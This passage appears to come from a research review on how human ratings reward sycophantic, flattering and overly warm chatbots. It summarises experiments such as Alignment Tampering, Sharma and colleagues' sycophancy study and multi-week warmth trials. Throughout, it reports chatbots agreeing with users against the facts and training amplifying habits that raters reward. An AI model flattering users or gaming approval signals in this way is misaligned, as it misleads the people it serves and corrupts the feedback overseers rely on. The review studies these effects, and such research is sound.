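In the examples so far, people reward flattery or can't see a failure. A habit that raters don't like can also spread if it happens to occur in the better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with the habit of using the word "AI", which they deliberately chose to be harmless.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond in two ways to prompts containing the phrase "can you". About half the time it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI", and otherwise it tended to give a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time.

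The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters who judged the same kind of pairs also chose the good answers containing "AI" over the poor ones without it. The word appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in about 1%.

The covariance formula explains the rise. Even if r measured quality perfectly, the word would have a positive covariance with r, because the original model put it in the better answers. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models. Although these models preferred answers without the word, best-of-N sampling with them still made it more common. The effect vanished when the researchers made the answers with and without the word about equally good.

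At this stage approval rises because the answers are better, so the rise isn't inflation. The inflation comes from the reward model. It learns from rankings in which the word "AI" and the quality nearly always appear together, so it rewards both. When the team gave their own reward model new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time, so the word now earned reward without any extra quality. Training with the tampered data also made the word more common in two models that had no such link to begin with, although the increases were much smaller, from 10% to 21% of answers in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

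Flattery could spread by the same route if a model's most helpful answers also tended to be its most flattering. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word "AI" and quality into their model, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. With a weaker link, where answers containing "AI" were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%.

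### How much of the sycophancy comes from human feedback

Human feedback may not be the main reason real chatbots flatter people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to connect feedback with flattery, also presents some of the best evidence for other causes.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments that Anthropic collected, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of approval. But people also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

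Their tests of the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 also gave mixed results. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the reward model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, though on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who saw the agreeing answers and the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

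The effect on behaviour depended on the kind of sycophancy and the method of training. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made a chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes, and its comments on a text came to depend more on whether the user liked it. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on example answers probably also contribute.

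The reward model may still be at fault, because a reward can fail to correct an existing problem as well as create a new one. Sharma and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward had strongly opposed it, and it didn't.

More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries.

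Part of this preference is justified, since an AI should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer for these claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

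They didn't train models on these judgments, though, and a small preference in the data can have a large effect on behaviour. Leaving out ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer by odds of 35.5 to 24.9. A Bradley-Terry reward model would convert those odds to a reward difference of log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. If 30% of a model's answers were agreeable initially, the exact formula with β = 0.1 would raise that share to 94%. Even Community Alignment's gap of 1.5 points would raise it to 54%. These figures are too high as forecasts, because they assume that agreement adds the same reward on every prompt and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. The mixed results for Claude 2 show how far real training can depart from that. But the figures do mean that a weak preference among raters doesn't rule out feedback as an important cause.

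The same study found two sources of sycophancy that don't depend on human raters. The first is AI judges, which some developers use in place of people to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 values or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values were 0.3 percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't, and after 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points. The team chose these values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy. Of 20 values picked at random, some increased it and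 others reduced it.

The second source is the information a chatbot has about the user during the conversation. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement increased in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were not trained between the two measurements, so this part of the effect comes from the context, which fits OpenAI's remark about memory. Earlier training may still have made some models more responsive to the profile than others.

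## How much flattery and framing raise the approval people give

Both accounts of approval inflation depend on people rewarding something other than quality. Preference data is weak evidence of this because the answers in each pair differ in many ways. Researchers can test it by randomly assigning people to an AI that flatters them or to one that doesn't, and comparing the ratings.

### Ratings of an AI that takes the user's side

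*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had blamed the person asking and GPT-4o had excused them. Each participant read a reply that either excused the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

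In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the replies. For the imagined disputes, GPT-4o rewrote its own excuses to follow the forum's arguments while keeping the same style. For the live chats, they told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Each chatbot was following its instruction whatever the merits of the case, so the second one disapproved even of people who had done nothing wrong.

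People rated the AI's replies as higher quality when it took their side. On a scale from 1 to 7, the difference was 0.64 points in the first experiment, 0.90 in the second and 0.46 in the live chats, an increase of 9–15%. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also trusted the AI that took their side 6–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The imagined disputes are better evidence of inflation than the live chats because the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, and participants gave the higher rating to the reply that was worse by that standard. The live chats had no such standard, and some participants may have been right to prefer the chatbot that backed them. The effect in the live chats was also moderate, since if 0.46 points is a 9% increase, the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7.

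Many of the high ratings were probably sincere. Participants who had talked to the approving chatbot judged themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who has come to believe they did nothing wrong will naturally think a reply excusing them was accurate. The freelance marketplace exposed inflation by asking employers for a private opinion. That check would not work here, because the chatbot may have changed participants' private opinions too.

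A warmer tone made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants read replies written in the voice of a close friend, and others read the same content in a neutral tone. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on quality ratings, willingness to return or how far participants thought they were in the right. The one exception was moral trust (belief in the AI's integrity), where a friendly tone reduced the approving reply's advantage. The experiment could have been too small to detect a small effect of tone, but making a chatbot sound more neutral is unlikely to remove the inflation if the chatbot still tells users they were right.

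### Rewarding flattery or punishing disagreement

The gap in ratings between an approving and a disapproving AI could come from people raising their ratings when told they are right or lowering them when told they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition that could separate these effects, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

The difference matters for training. Suppose an AI writes three equally good answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward. The invented figures below use a bonus or penalty of 0.5.

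| Answer | Reward if people like flattery | Push from training | Reward if people dislike disagreement | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user | 0 | −0.17 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Stays neutral | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Flatters the user | 0.5 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.17 |

If people like flattery, training favours the flattering answer over both the neutral answer and the one that disagrees. If they only dislike disagreement, training moves the AI away from contradicting users but doesn't favour flattery over neutrality. Without the neutral answer, the two cases look identical, because training pushes against disagreement by 0.25 and towards flattery by 0.25 in both. Experiments that compare only approval with disapproval therefore can't be used to predict whether an AI will become ever more effusive or merely stop correcting people. Either change would be selective inflation,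 and users would lose some useful criticism.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came closer to an answer by including an assistant with its ordinary behaviour. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The default version had no special instructions, and the objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version supported users and criticised them gently, and the hard-sycophantic version agreed with them even at the expense of the facts.

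In the first study, 200 people each discussed three contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and then rated that version on five-point scales. The table shows these ratings alongside the results of automated tests of the same versions.

| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Accepted the user's assumptions | Satisfaction, compared with default | Respect, compared with default |
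|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 20% | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Default | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 45% | 59% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | 72% | −0.12 | +0.03 |

(The ratings in the last two rows come from subtracting the gaps that Naveed and Fain report between the objective version and each of the others.)

Participants approved of the objective version considerably less than the default, and of the sycophantic versions essentially no more than the default. Only the decreases for the objective version were statistically significant. Participants also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the default.

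The study could have missed a reward for flattery, even though its results appear to show only a penalty for disagreement. The default assistant already agreed with users often. In one test with two possible answers, it matched the user's opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and the 50% expected from an assistant that ignored the user's opinion. People may like agreement but get enough of it from an ordinary assistant. The default's average satisfaction was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a more flattering version to score higher. With only about fifty people per version, a small gain could also have gone undetected.

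It is also unclear whether disagreement itself caused the lower ratings. The objective version may have been blunter, despite its instructions, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed agreement and tone together. People also lost confidence more often with the objective version, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. Some people may enjoy a conversation less when it makes them doubt their opinion, even if the doubt is warranted.

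The second study suggests that the objective version's feedback was no worse. Each of 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with comments from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. However, the emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, and a harder task might have shown a difference.

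Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the experiment, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or an ordinary one. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one.

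Two experiments with different tasks therefore found that people rated an ordinary chatbot about as well as a deliberately agreeable one. This changes how to interpret the result from Cheng and colleagues, whose approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Their experiment roughly compared ordinary behaviour with determined disapproval. It measures how much approval a developer would lose by making a chatbot side against users, and is weaker evidence that adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot could gain approval.

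### Where more validation stops helping

An experiment with more than two or three levels can show whether approval keeps rising as flattery increases. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used five:

1. Critical replies questioned the user's perspective.
2. Neutral replies neither supported nor opposed it.
3. Affirmative replies supported it politely and within limits.
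4. Sycophantic replies praised the user and took their side.
5. Hyper-sycophantic replies glorified the user's perspective.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies to descriptions of conflicts, and three experts checked that the levels could be told apart. One group of 501 people read about personal conflicts, and another group of 502 read about conflicts at work. Both groups rated the AI on seven-point scales for trust, competence and warmth.

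Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell at both sycophantic levels. This fall was clearest in work and task-related conflicts. Warmth generally peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts the most extreme flattery raised it again.

If approval peaks at a moderate level of flattery, that could explain why the other experiments seem to disagree. Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving reply, which was close to the critical level, with GPT-4o's ordinary excuses, which were probably near affirmative or sycophantic. The excuses could score higher even if more flattery would have lowered their score. Naveed and Fain started from a default that may already have been near the peak, in which case further agreement could raise approval only a little.

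The curve may exaggerate how much people dislike flattery in ordinary use. Participants read a series of replies, so they could compare a gushing one with a measured one, while a chatbot user normally sees a single answer. They also read about other people's conflicts, and excessive praise is easier to recognise when it is for a stranger's judgment than for one's own. Yu and Rau did not measure satisfaction or enjoyment, and someone might trust a flatterer less but still click thumbs-up.

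### Praise without a dispute

Of the experiments covered here, the oldest gives the clearest evidence that people like flattery. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The people who received flattery knew it had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had done better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably than people who received generic feedback. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise.

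Nobody in this experiment was told they were wrong, so a dislike of disagreement can't explain the result. But 41 people divided among three conditions is a small sample, and praise from a computer was more of a novelty in 1997. The participants also rated an interaction that included praise for their own contribution, which is closer to a chatbot commenting on a user's essay than to one answering a factual question.

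People can recognise heavy flattery from modern chatbots. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher overall than those designed not to be. The gap was 2.2 for agreement and 1.9 for obsequiousness, but only 0.5 for excitement. Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily stop it from inflating ratings, as participants in *Silicon Sycophants* gave higher ratings even though they knew the praise they received was empty.

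In a study of 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it moved its opinion towards the user's or kept its own. The complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic and trustworthy when it changed its opinion to match the user's, while the neutral one seemed more so. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people noticed the changes of opinion much less when the chatbot didn't compliment them.

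An AI trained on approval might therefore learn to agree with users without praising them, since obvious praise can reveal the agreement as sycophantic. Developers who look for sycophancy by searching for compliments could then miss it. However, the experiment measured trust and authenticity rather than approval, and a user who has just been complimented may still give the answer a high score.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues on political topics. In the first, 1,083 participants talked to a validating chatbot, a challenging one, an ordinary one or a control. The third separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. They report that one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable.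 A chatbot could therefore gain approval by validating users while giving them balanced facts, and checking its factual claims would not reveal the inflated approval.

### Wording, length and layout

An answer can also gain approval from its presentation, whether or not it agrees with the user. The simplest way to measure this is to keep the text the same and change how it is presented. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points out of 7 and moral trust by 1.09. Because the text was identical, the difference can't reflect quality. The effect is about as large as that of taking the user's side, but a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can't gain approval this way.

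Chatbots do control how confident they sound. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive. Because models wrote the answers, the content may have varied along with the wording, so this comparison is less exact than the one with labels.

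Confident wording is a particular problem because raters often use it to judge accuracy. This is reasonable with a well-calibrated expert, who sounds sure when they are likely to be right. But when training rewards a confident tone on every answer, the tone no longer indicates accuracy, and raters who still rely on it will overrate wrong answers.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people read an AI's explanation and estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The study measured confidence rather than approval, but raters have an obvious reason to give higher scores to answers they think are more likely to be right.

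For layout, the best-known evidence comes from votes in Chatbot Arena. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to the usual statistical model of these votes:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · (style of A − style of B).

γ measures how much a stylistic feature helps when the two models are equally strong. The features were length, headings, lists and bold text. All had positive coefficients, and length had by far the largest. After adjusting for these features, some models fell in the rankings and others rose.

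We cannot tell from the votes how much of this is inflation. A longer answer may include a detail that the user needed, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, so γ combines influence with some real quality. Subtracting all of it would penalise useful explanations. A better test of layout would show different people the same sentences with and without headings and bullet points, and check whether the formatted version also helped them complete a task. If formatting raised ratings without improving performance, the extra approval would be inflation.

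### The effects side by side

The experiments use different scales, so the table also gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a gain of 0.6 points is 10% of the range on a scale from 1 to 7 and 15% on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Comparison | Measure and scale | Difference | Share of scale | Is the answer's quality constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Approving minus disapproving | Quality, 1–7 | 0.64 and 0.90 | 11% and 15% | No, the verdicts are opposite |
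| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approving minus disapproving | Quality, 1–7 | 0.46 | 8% | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, source label | Human label minus AI label | Quality, 1–7 | 0.64 | 11% | Yes, the text is identical |
| Naveed and Fain | Default minus objective | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 0.64 | 16% | No |
| Naveed and Fain | Hard-sycophantic minus default | Satisfaction, 1–5 | −0.12, not significant | −3% | No |
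| Yu and Rau | Five levels of validation | Trust and competence, 1–7 | Peak at neutral or affirmative | n/a | No |

The shares are only a rough guide, because people don't use every scale in the same way. Still, the effects of agreeing with the user are all moderate, at about a tenth or a sixth of the scale. No experiment in the table found a gain from making an ordinary chatbot more flattering. Most of the experiments concern personal conflicts or political opinions, where people care about being right, so the effects could be smaller for a question about a spreadsheet.

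Only the label comparison keeps quality constant. In the imagined disputes, the approving reply was worse by the forum's standard, so any real difference in quality should have lowered its rating, and the inflation may be larger than the gap in ratings. In the policy discussions, it is unclear which version gave better answers. The objective version was more accurate under pressure in separate tests, but those tests used different questions.

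All these results come from single sessions or questionnaires, while multi-week trials can measure how approval changes with repeated use.

### How to separate the two explanations

A better experiment would estimate the reward for agreement, the penalty for disagreement and the effect of praise separately:

rating = quality + a·(agrees) − d·(disagrees) + f·(praises) + noise.

Each term in brackets is 1 if the answer does what the term describes and 0 otherwise. Cheng and colleagues measured roughly a + d, plus the effect of any praise in the approving replies. If people like flattery, f would be positive, and a might be too. If they dislike disagreement, d would be positive.

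An answer that agrees with the user normally has different content from one that disagrees, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement itself raises approval. Researchers could avoid this by varying the user's position and keeping the answer the same. For example, they could ask which of two defensible plans a small charity should adopt. They would randomly assign a third of the participants to argue for the first plan, a third to argue for the second, and the rest to take no position yet. Everyone would then read the same answer recommending the first plan. It would agree with the first group and disagree with the second, while the third group would have no view for it to support or reject. This design would also avoid the need for a neutral reply, which users may take as approval.

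Half of each group would see one extra sentence praising their thinking in general terms. This makes six groups, and that sentence is the only difference in what they read. If people mainly dislike disagreement, the group the answer disagrees with would give lower ratings than the other two, which would rate it about equally. If people like agreement, the group the answer agrees with would give higher ratings than the group with no position. If people like flattery, the extra sentence would raise ratings in all three groups.

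People probably care less about a position that a researcher gave them than about a quarrel with a friend, so the effects could be smaller than in the live chats. The experiment should therefore be able to detect about half the gap found there, or 0.23 points. The uncertainty that Cheng and colleagues report implies that individual quality ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A standard rule for the number of people needed on each side of a comparison, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

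n ≈ 16 · (1.4 / 0.23)² ≈ 600.

Each position would need 600 people, half with praise and half without. The total of 1,800 is fewer than Cheng and colleagues recruited for their three experiments.

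## Whether repeated exposure raises approval or wears it out

Most experiments on flattery measure approval after a single session, but many people use the same chatbot for months. Over that time, they might come to like it more just because they are used to it, which would inflate approval even if its answers stayed the same. Or they might tire of its flattery and warmth, and the approval gained that way would shrink even if the developer did nothing.

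### Familiarity and boredom

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure alone makes people like a thing more. In one of his experiments, 72 people practised pronouncing made-up "Turkish" words, which appeared up to 25 times each, and then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was. Each word appeared often for some participants and rarely for others, so the pleasant sound of particular words could not explain the result. The effect also appeared with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, so it did not depend on pronunciation getting easier.

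The first few exposures raised ratings the most. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which participants might already have seen a thousand times. By the same reasoning, more exposure would do little to raise a daily user's approval of chatbots in general, though they could still come to like a new chatbot's style as it became familiar.

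A meta-analysis of 81 articles found that liking typically increases at first with repeated exposure and then falls. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of voting behaviour, the increase is reliable at about 10 presentations but can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes one explanation, which is that people first relax as they learn that something is harmless and later get bored with it.

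The timing of the question also matters. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that in mere-exposure experiments, people usually see something repeatedly and judge it only afterwards. Studies that ask for a judgment at every repetition tend to find that ratings fall. A user who sees a thumbs-up button under every answer is closer to being in the second kind of study.

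The effect of repetition may also depend on how much people like something at first. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) found that repeated exposure made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant, but did not change ratings of very pleasant or unpleasant ones. If the same is true of chatbots, a plain one should gain more from familiarity than one people like very much from the start.

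These experiments are only a rough guide, because a chatbot gives new answers each time and only its style repeats. Two large trials have tested the question directly with chatbots.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was one of five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed lived experiences and tried to build a relationship with the user.

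The researchers made these versions by steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of answers in which one answer sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers makes its answers warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. Multiplying the vector by a number λ sets the strength, and the trial used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

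Steering is harder for a user to undo than a written instruction. When users in simulated tests asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point warmth scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. Participants in the cold group therefore couldn't easily make the chatbot warmer.

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points.

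Only about half of that change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. This is a small loss on a 100-point scale, and the warm versions were still ahead when the trial ended. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month, as the mere-exposure effect would predict for a plain chatbot.

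The warm versions led on helpfulness ratings by an average of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the gap did not change detectably over the month. People apparently enjoyed the warmth without mistaking it for usefulness. Training on helpfulness ratings from this trial would therefore have rewarded warmth very little, whereas training on engagement ratings would have rewarded it strongly.

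The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional and personal lives and half to debate government policy. Participants rated the emotional conversations more likeable and engaging at first, but these advantages faded too, and over the whole month the emotional conversations were rated 4.3 points less helpful than the policy debates. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made no difference to any of the three ratings.

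Approval peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at full strength, much as trust peaked at a moderate level of validation in Yu and Rau's experiment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28, which is closer to the most popular setting than to the coldest one.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a separate test, sycophancy rose steadily from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial therefore can't show whether people got bored with the flattery, the jokes, or the stories about experiences the chatbot never had.

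### How much a first impression overstates later approval

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The formula for how rewarded habits grow shows how this could affect a trained model. Suppose a model's answers are either warm or cold, the reward is the engagement rating divided by 100, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, a first-session lead of 0.11 for warm answers multiplies their odds by exp(0.11/0.1) ≈ 3.0, while a twentieth-session lead of 0.04 multiplies them by exp(0.04/0.1) ≈ 1.5.

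| When the developer collects ratings | Warm version's lead | Share of warm answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 11 points | 56% |
| Twentieth session | 4 points | 39% |

Training on first impressions or on later opinions would make the model warmer, since people still preferred the warm versions at the end, but first impressions would push it further. If later opinions are the better guide to what people want, the extra 17 percentage points are an error that the developer would not see in tests that also rely on first impressions.

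### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this by asking participants each Friday whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. They also asked whether participants felt connected to the chatbot and understood by it, and combined those answers into a measure of perceived understanding.

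The next table shows how far the warm versions led the cold ones. The figures for sadness and understanding are estimates based on the average lead over the month and the reported weekly change.

| Measure, 0–100 | Lead at the start | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 11 | 4 |
| Helpful | None detected | None detected |
| Sad that the conversations are over | About 5 | About 7 |
| Perceived understanding | About 11 | About 9 |

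Sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the warm ones. At the end of the month, participants who had used a warm version rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek companionship from an AI in future, after adjusting for their earlier ratings.

The growth in sadness is less alarming than it looks. Most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the question may partly have measured ordinary regret at the end of a daily routine. Participants also grew sadder about leaving every version, including the cold ones, which they liked more over time. Only the small difference in growth between warm and cold versions is evidence that warmth makes people want a chatbot more while they like it less.

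The team also used a measure that wasn't a questionnaire. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Overall, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones.

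Liking and wanting diverged for 23% of individual participants, whose liking fell while their sadness rose. For another 45%, both rose. The researchers estimate that one extra person would fall into the first group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version's users also discussed emotional topics and the cold version's users discussed politics. The groups depend only on whether each person's liking and sadness trended up or down, so very small changes count as much as large ones.

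### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In their trial, 1,364 participants in the United States either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement could do harm.

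The researchers prepared the neutral version more carefully than in earlier experiments, using a second pass through the model to remove validating language from its answers. All versions had the same tone instructions.

Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood by it. Over the three weeks, ratings of feeling understood rose slightly for both the sycophantic and neutral versions, and faster for the sycophantic one. The other post-session ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

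Agreement did not visibly lose its advantage in this trial, but 12 sessions may be too few to show a decline. At the rate of decline in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions would still have led by about 7 points after 12 sessions. People may also tire more slowly of agreement about their own problems than of a chatbot's jokes and claimed experiences, because the problems change from day to day.

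Ratings of feeling understood rose in the American trial and fell in the British one. The difference between flattery and warmth probably doesn't fully explain this, because ratings also rose with the neutral chatbot in the American trial and fell with the cold chatbots in the British one. Something that affected the treatment and comparison groups alike must have moved ratings up in one trial and down in the other. The chatbot's memory is also unlikely to be the cause, because Ibrahim and colleagues erased it after every conversation and ratings still rose.

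The timing of the question is a more plausible explanation. The American participants answered after each conversation, so they could judge whether the chatbot had understood that day's problem. The British participants answered once a week, and their score combined how well they felt understood, how connected they felt to the chatbot, and whether it seemed aware of their thoughts. Someone could feel that a chatbot had followed what they said on a given day, yet decide over several weeks that it did not really know them.

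The conversations also differed. Each American session had at least seven exchanges about a personal dilemma. Half of the British participants spent the month debating policy with a chatbot that always argued in favour, which gave it less to understand about them. But Kirk and colleagues report that perceived understanding declined across all conditions, so it presumably fell in the emotional conversations too, which counts against topic as the explanation. The trials also used different models. Asking both sets of questions in a single trial would show how much the wording and timing matter.

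### Can approval limit itself?

The British trial offers some hope that inflation from warmth corrects itself. The warm versions' advantage shrank by 62% over 20 short sessions, without anyone redesigning the rating scale or retraining the model. If the trend continued in a straight line, the advantage would disappear at about session 32, less than three weeks after the trial ended. People also preferred a moderately warm version to the warmest one, and they did not rate warmer versions as more helpful, even on the first day. On this view, the influence term in a rating is mostly novelty, and a developer can remove much of it by asking for approval only after users know the chatbot well.

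The assumption of a straight line is the weakest part of this argument, since the lead could equally have levelled off at 3 points. The trial also didn't change each participant's chatbot, whereas developers keep retraining theirs. If users tire of one kind of charm, training on fresh approval will favour another that still wins approval. Approval could therefore keep rising through a series of styles even though people tire of each one, but neither trial tested this. Services also constantly gain new users, and warmth raises newcomers' approval most.

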